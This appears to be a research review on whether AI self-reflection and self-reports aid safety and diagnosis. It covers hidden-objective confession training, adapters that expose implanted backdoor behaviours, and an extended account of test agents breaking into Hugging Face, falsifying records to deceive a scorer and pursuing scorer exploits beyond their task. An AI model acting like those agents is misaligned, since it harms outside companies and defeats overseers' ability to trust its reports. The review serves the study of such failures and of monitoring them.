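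The best-known objection is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, also from 2023. It found that models often failed to improve, and sometimes did worse, when asked to review their reasoning without outside feedback on whether they were right. Some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, but a model wouldn't have those answers in ordinary use.

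Lee cites a 2026 study in which Yin Li treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as distinct abilities. Weaker models in the study corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. Li suggests this is because the errors stronger models still make are deeper and harder to correct.

A model that gets a sum wrong because it misremembers a formula will probably use the same formula to check its answer. Unsafe responses can be easier to check, because a model can compare them with a written rule that doesn't contain the same mistake. Such a rule provides some of the outside information that models lacked in the mathematical experiments.

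### Criticising a draft before sending it

Bell and colleagues' method, also called Reflect, relies on this difference. It involves no training, and the same model carries out every step.

1. The model receives a user's request together with a list of principles, and drafts a response.
2. It scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. If any score is below 3, it writes a critique that explains how the draft falls short. Otherwise it sends the draft.
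4. With the critique in its context, it writes a revised response.

In one example, a user asked where to buy a gun for protection, and the draft response described licensed dealers and legal checks. The model scored this draft 2 on considering all perspectives. It wrote in its critique that attitudes to guns differ between communities, and the revised response mentioned this. The critique comes before the revision, so it can influence the revision.

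The researchers tested three models on 500 prompts from each of two collections designed to provoke bad responses. They wrote a separate list of principles for each collection, and a larger model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the responses broke them. The violation rate is the percentage of judgements that found a violation, averaged over the principles.

| Prompts and principles | Model | Draft | After Reflect |
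|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, 12 principles | GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| | Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF, 10 principles | GPT-4.1 Mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Pointing out where a particular draft broke a principle seems to have helped. The models already had the principles when they wrote their drafts, so the improvement didn't come from telling them what the principles were. The researchers would expect this, because they think models are better at recognising violations in a finished text than at avoiding them while writing it.

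But many of the principles have little to do with safety. One requires a historical parallel from a non-Western context, and another requires the model to avoid treating humans as the centre of everything. The percentages therefore measure how well the models follow unusual instructions, including some about safety. Reflect also gives a model a second attempt and more computation, and Bell and colleagues didn't compare accurate critiques with inaccurate ones, so their main results can't show how much the accuracy of the critique matters. A critique in Reflect also describes what is wrong with the draft, not what caused the model to write it.

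More revision doesn't always help. The researchers adapted Self-Refine to their principles and tested it with GPT-4.1 Mini. On the 12 difficult principles, one round lowered violations to 1.8%, and further rounds lowered them to 1.4% but used 28 times the original amount of text. On principles the model already followed well, one round raised violations from 0.27% to 0.60%. The increase is small, but Reflect has the model score its draft first partly to avoid making good responses worse.

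Words in the context also had less effect when they went against the model's training. Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a short list of principles and ran Reflect on harmful requests. The responses became more combative, but in those the researchers inspected, the model still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests. The disposition to refuse persisted despite a critique based on the altered principles, so a harmful disposition might also persist despite a good critique.

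Reflect can also produce training data for changing the disposition itself. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,664 revised responses, leaving out the critiques that had led to them. When they then tested the model without the list of principles, its average score rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, close to the full method's 4.65.

Using the fine-tuned models inside Reflect could give worse results than using an ordinary model. Bell and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had learned to mention principles by name, which made their drafts look compliant. When the models scored their own drafts, they may have passed some that didn't follow the principles in substance, leaving those drafts uncorrected.

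### Reflection in the middle of an answer

Reflect needs separate steps around the model. Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained models to reflect without those steps. They added a special token that marks the start of a reflection. The model can produce this token partway through a response and, if the response has begun to go wrong, recover before finishing.

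This acts on the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in shallow safety training, where a model that had started a harmful answer usually completed it. A reflection in the middle of a harmful answer changes the relevant probability from

p(harmful continuation | harmful beginning)

to

p(harmful continuation | harmful beginning, reflection)

Training can make the model more likely to begin a reflection at the right moment and to act on it once written. This training is designed to put the model's explanation immediately before the words it is meant to influence, which is also where Mythos 5 responded best to reminders.

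Huang and colleagues report that their harmfulness measure, HCR, fell from 13.8% to 4.1%, while the models became more helpful. Safety also improved under several kinds of attack that the training hadn't targeted, including one designed to defeat the method. This is better evidence than Reflect's that reflection can correct unsafe behaviour, because it concerns harmful responses rather than a list of unusual principles.

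It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reflection's content, since Qi and colleagues' model learned to recover from harmful openings by just switching to a refusal. Researchers could measure what the reflection adds by training two copies of a model on the same recoveries, with written reflections included for only one copy, and testing both on attacks not used in training.

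## Do developers need the model's own account to diagnose a failure?

A model's explanation of its behaviour may help developers correct that behaviour, even if the explanation doesn't change it directly. Developers need to notice the failure, think of possible causes, test them, and check that the fix has worked. The model's own account can help with each step, though developers can often get the same information another way.

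### Getting a model to admit a hidden objective

Asking the model is the easiest way to look for an unnoticed fault, but models sometimes lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make the answers more honest with a method they call self-report fine-tuning.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate 385 high-school questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and built two short conversations around each question. In one, the assistant answers correctly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant confirms it. In the other, the assistant answers incorrectly and admits this when asked. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 770 conversations, training it on the wrong answers as well as the admissions so that it would learn to admit its own mistakes.

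They tested the model on tasks of 20 to 150 turns that had nothing to do with school questions. The system prompt gave it a hidden objective and told it to keep this secret. In one task, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors and secretly choose only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. In another, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective and scored the answers by

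F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The fine-tuned model averaged an F1 score of 0.98 across four tasks. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it never admitted to a hidden objective. F1 combines recall, the share of runs with a hidden objective in which the model admits to one, and precision, the share of admissions that are true. A model would score 0.98 if it admitted its objective in 97 of 100 runs that had one and falsely claimed one in 1 of 100 runs that didn't.

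When asked follow-up questions, the fine-tuned model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. On three of the four tasks, the fine-tuned model revealed just as much when the researchers had given it an innocent cover story to use. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked well, but asking an open question about the secret objective led to more denials and refusals. Models in the CHIVE experiments also did worse on open questions.

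The main limitation is that the hidden objective was in the prompt, where GPT-4.1 could read it, so the training only had to overcome the model's tendency to conceal it. Li, Phuong and Tan note that the model described its instructions whether or not it had succeeded in following them. A developer with access to the system prompt could read the same instructions. A fault that a model acquires in training isn't in its context, so the model would have to detect the fault before it could report it honestly.

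In this experiment, the fine-tuned model learned to confess when questioned, but it still carried out its hidden objectives, and evaded a monitoring model, about as often as before.

### Reports of behaviour learned in training

Other researchers have tried to get models to report what fine-tuning has taught them. Introspection Adapters does this with an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model without changing its original weights. The researchers train a single adapter on many models in which they have implanted known behaviours. They can then attach it to a new model and ask that model to describe its own behaviour.

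*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested this on seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a different hidden behaviour. One version replied in French whenever a rare marker appeared in the prompt. Another gave safe recipes for most dishes but added a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. An eighth version, with no hidden behaviour, served as a control.

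The adapter's rate of correct reports ranged from 1.00 to 0.00, depending on the behaviour and how the researchers had fine-tuned the model. Where the rate was near zero, the model still answered, and more than 95% of the time it described a behaviour it didn't have. A developer who didn't already know the behaviour would have no easy way to tell these reports from the correct ones.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), trains a new adapter for each model.

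1. The developer runs the model on up to 500 examples from its fine-tuning data and on the same number of ordinary prompts, recording its internal activity just before it starts to answer.
2. Subtracting one average from the other gives a pattern associated with the fine-tuning: behaviour direction = average activity on fine-tuning data − average activity on ordinary prompts.
3. The developer trains the adapter on general questions, such as whether there is anything unusual about how the model responds. The training rewards internal activity that resembles this pattern while the model answers.
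4. A further term in the training keeps the model describing the behaviour rather than performing it. The French-speaking version, for example, should write in English that it sometimes replies in French.

SAR detected all seven behaviours and produced roughly half as many false reports. When Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced the behaviour direction with a random one, the model no longer reported the behaviour, so the reports seem to depend on what the model learned. They also found that SAR could reveal broad misalignment that wasn't obvious from the fine-tuning data.

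This last ability may be the most useful, because a developer using SAR must have the fine-tuning data and can therefore read it. In the French example, 30% of the training conversations contained the marker and a French reply, and a quick search would probably find that pattern. A developer would find it much harder to predict from a set of false trivia answers that a model will start to behave badly elsewhere.

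SAR's reports still need testing. Some training answers begin by agreeing that something about the model's replies is unusual, which may encourage the model to invent an unusual behaviour if it has none. Developers can test a report by trying the trigger it describes and seeing whether the behaviour appears.

### What written reasoning revealed about the Hugging Face attack

These experiments used faults that researchers had planted, but developers investigating a real incident have to work with whatever records survive. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research learned about the attack in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts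 with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents didn't report what they were doing. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent tried to. Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did (Galetti, 2026, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*). But the agents' reasoning contained enough evidence to raise the alarm. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

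Reading the agents' written reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score their work, 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

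The agents were interested in the scorer because they misunderstood how it worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. Within hours, agents found a way to produce the proof of success without doing the task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and METR believes the false proof would have passed. So if the agents had known how the scorer worked, they might have cheated on the test without attacking anyone.

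The chains of thought suggest changes such as removing the impossible tasks and describing the scoring accurately, whereas someone who saw only the break-in might conclude that OpenAI should guard the test's solutions better. These changes would not necessarily correct the agents' willingness to attack an outside company. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one continued, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

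Investigators also needed evidence beyond the agents' reasoning. The reasoning showed what the agents believed about the scorer, but investigators had to know how OpenAI had set up the test to learn that this belief was false. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be completed as intended. The message board showed how the agents influenced each other, which no single chain of thought could show. METR traced assignments on the board and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the same coordinating agent.

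METR also used the board to check whether the transcripts were complete. Researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although small parts of many transcripts were missing.

The transcripts weren't entirely trustworthy either. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions to try to deceive the scorer. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Agents didn't show a similar tendency to alter their chains of thought. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on that text. If so, developers have another reason to avoid training on it.

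The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the exact counts make it seem. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the agents' reasons, and they didn't have time to check the results carefully. About 5% of the agents were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted something malicious to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. An agent's flattering account of itself can therefore affect a diagnosis even when no person reads it.

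The investigators also couldn't test the motives by experiment. An unreleased research model had carried out about 95% of the attack, and OpenAI had shut off access to it, so METR couldn't question it or run it again. With access, researchers could have given some agents an accurate description of the scorer and counted how many still looked for ways to attack other systems. Without that experiment, the false belief remains a well-supported hypothesis about the cause.

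### What other methods can find

Developers who still have the model can investigate it in several ways without relying on what it writes about itself.

| Method | What it can find that a self-report may miss | What a self-report can offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the model with a changed input | Whether a particular feature of the input affected the behaviour | Suggestions about which feature to change |
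| Retraining without suspected data | Which examples taught the behaviour | A description of the behaviour without another training run |
| Reading internal activity | Concepts that influence the model but don't appear in its text | A plan spread over a long task, in ordinary language |

Rerunning the model with changed inputs, as CHIVE did with Gemma, gives the most direct evidence about causes in the input. But investigators can only test changes that someone has thought of, and a self-report may suggest one that isn't obvious. Some incidents are also hard to repeat. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents reacting to one another over several days, so investigators might learn little about the group by changing one agent's prompt.

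Researchers can find where a behaviour came from by removing suspected training data or adding data that may have been missing, as Anthropic did when it diagnosed the blackmail. In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. Many agents wrote in their reasoning about helping their "peers", which is consistent with this explanation but can't establish where the habit came from. Researchers would need to train a copy of the model without the collaboration exercises and see whether its agents still joined in. That is expensive for a large model, and the result may be unclear if several parts of the training encouraged the same habit.

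Reading a model's internal activity is attractive when the model has a reason to misreport. Henry argues that a model that behaves differently when watched can defeat a behavioural test, but not obviously a tool that reads its computation. He found no mention of such tools in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own, and complains that the investigators' evidence was mostly the agents' descriptions of themselves. His complaint understates what the investigators learned from the message board and the design of the test, but it fairly describes the evidence about motives.

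It isn't clear that internal readings would have helped. Henry himself quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents in complex environments. In 2026, Anthropic tried to put internal activity into words with its Natural Language Autoencoders. These descriptions still need testing, because a concept can be active inside a model without causing the behaviour, and the tools in the CHIVE experiments hardly ever identified a cause. In its chain of thought, an agent at least tends to give reasons for its steps, as when it writes that it will look for information about the scorer because its task is impossible. The reason may be false, but an investigator can test it.

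The methods can also work together, as in SAR, which uses a reading of internal activity to prompt a self-report.

### Checking whether the fix worked

After retraining the model, developers might ask it again whether it has the fault. An admission becomes weaker evidence as the fault becomes rarer. Suppose a model falsely admits to a hidden objective in 1% of runs without one, the upper end of what Li, Phuong and Tan found. If 300 of 1,000 runs have a hidden objective, the other 700 produce about 7 false admissions, and nearly all admissions are true. If only 1 run in 1,000 has a hidden objective, there are about 10 false admissions for each true one. Developers would then have to check each admission against what the model had done.

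Reporting adapters, like the observer trained on Qwen, might become inaccurate once developers correct the model. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that SAR's reports tracked a behaviour as the model acquired it. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reports would stop after further training removed the behaviour. An adapter designed to keep the old pattern active might still report a fault that no longer affected the model's answers.

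The reasoning a model wrote during the original failure may be more useful at this stage than a new self-report, because it can help developers design the test. To check a correction after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could put new agents in a simulation, give them impossible tasks, lead them to believe that the scorer would inspect their methods, and let them find messages from other agents proposing an attack. If the agents behaved well on solvable tasks but misbehaved under these conditions, the correction wouldn't have fixed the original fault. Developers who knew only about the break-in might never think to test impossible tasks.

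### Should developers judge explanations by their usefulness?

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better decisions and act effectively. For example, a doctor could treat a model's explanation as an argument for or against a diagnosis and judge it on the evidence, even if it didn't describe how the model had reached its answer. Explanations could also help people audit and debug systems that act on their own.

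They argue, in part, that the usual tests of faithfulness suit language models badly. Many of these tests remove the words that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. But a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, so it may still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. An edited prompt can also read so unnaturally that the model refuses to answer.

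Some of these objections apply only to careless tests, not to all tests that alter the input. CHIVE samples repeatedly so that one chance answer doesn't decide the result, and its code still looked natural after the parameters were renamed. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if a model predicts the same sentiment without the words it claimed to rely on, that is evidence against its explanation. Their claim that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs is too strong, since the models in the introspective coupling experiments could describe changes in their own behaviour that nobody had trained them to describe.

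The bigger difficulty is that usefulness and faithfulness are hard to separate in a diagnosis. When the coding agent blamed a deadline, rerunning the task without the deadline was useful and also tested whether the explanation was faithful. If developers skip the experiment and go straight to retraining, an explanation can seem more useful than it was. For example, if a developer trained Claude on more sums after reading its false account of carrying the 1, the account might seem to have led to a successful fix, although the same training would have worked without it. To measure actionability properly, researchers would have to compare fixes made with and without the explanation.

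Herrewijnen and colleagues' proposal is compatible with this reply, because they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. Their proposal is most persuasive when a person, such as a doctor, can check the argument independently. Developers who ask why an agent attacked a company usually can't judge the answer by its merits as an argument, and need to know whether it correctly explains the agent's behaviour.

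### Does accountability require readable reasons?

Diagnosis also matters to people outside the company. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not make AI harder to scrutinise. They open with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

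The Hugging Face inquiry gives their position some support. Records of the break-in could show what the agents did, but the chains of thought also showed that many agents had recognised the attack as outside their task. It is therefore unlikely that they simply misunderstood their permissions, and OpenAI may need to do more than make those permissions clearer.

But institutions have long held people and organisations responsible without being able to follow every step of their decisions. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) argues that governments since the eighteenth century have had to manage processes that nobody can fully survey, and have built systems of specialists, monitoring and audits to do it. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) proposes more emphasis on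 monitoring outcomes. A regulator could hold OpenAI responsible for the attack because its agents carried it out and its safeguards failed, without deciding why any particular agent took part.

The law may not require a causal account. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that what matters in law is the reasons that justify an institution's decision, and that people also invent explanations for their behaviour after the fact. A public body can defend a decision by showing that it follows the rules, regardless of how the official or model reached it. *On AI "Black Boxes"* predicts limits to how fully anyone can explain a neural network, so developers might be unable to comply with a law that required complete explanations.

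These replies work well for assigning responsibility and for decisions that an institution can justify afterwards, but less well for an attack, which has no acceptable justification and which the victim would want prevented. Monitoring outcomes would have detected the Hugging Face break-in only after it had happened, whereas OpenAI believes that monitoring the agents' reasoning would have given more than a day's warning.
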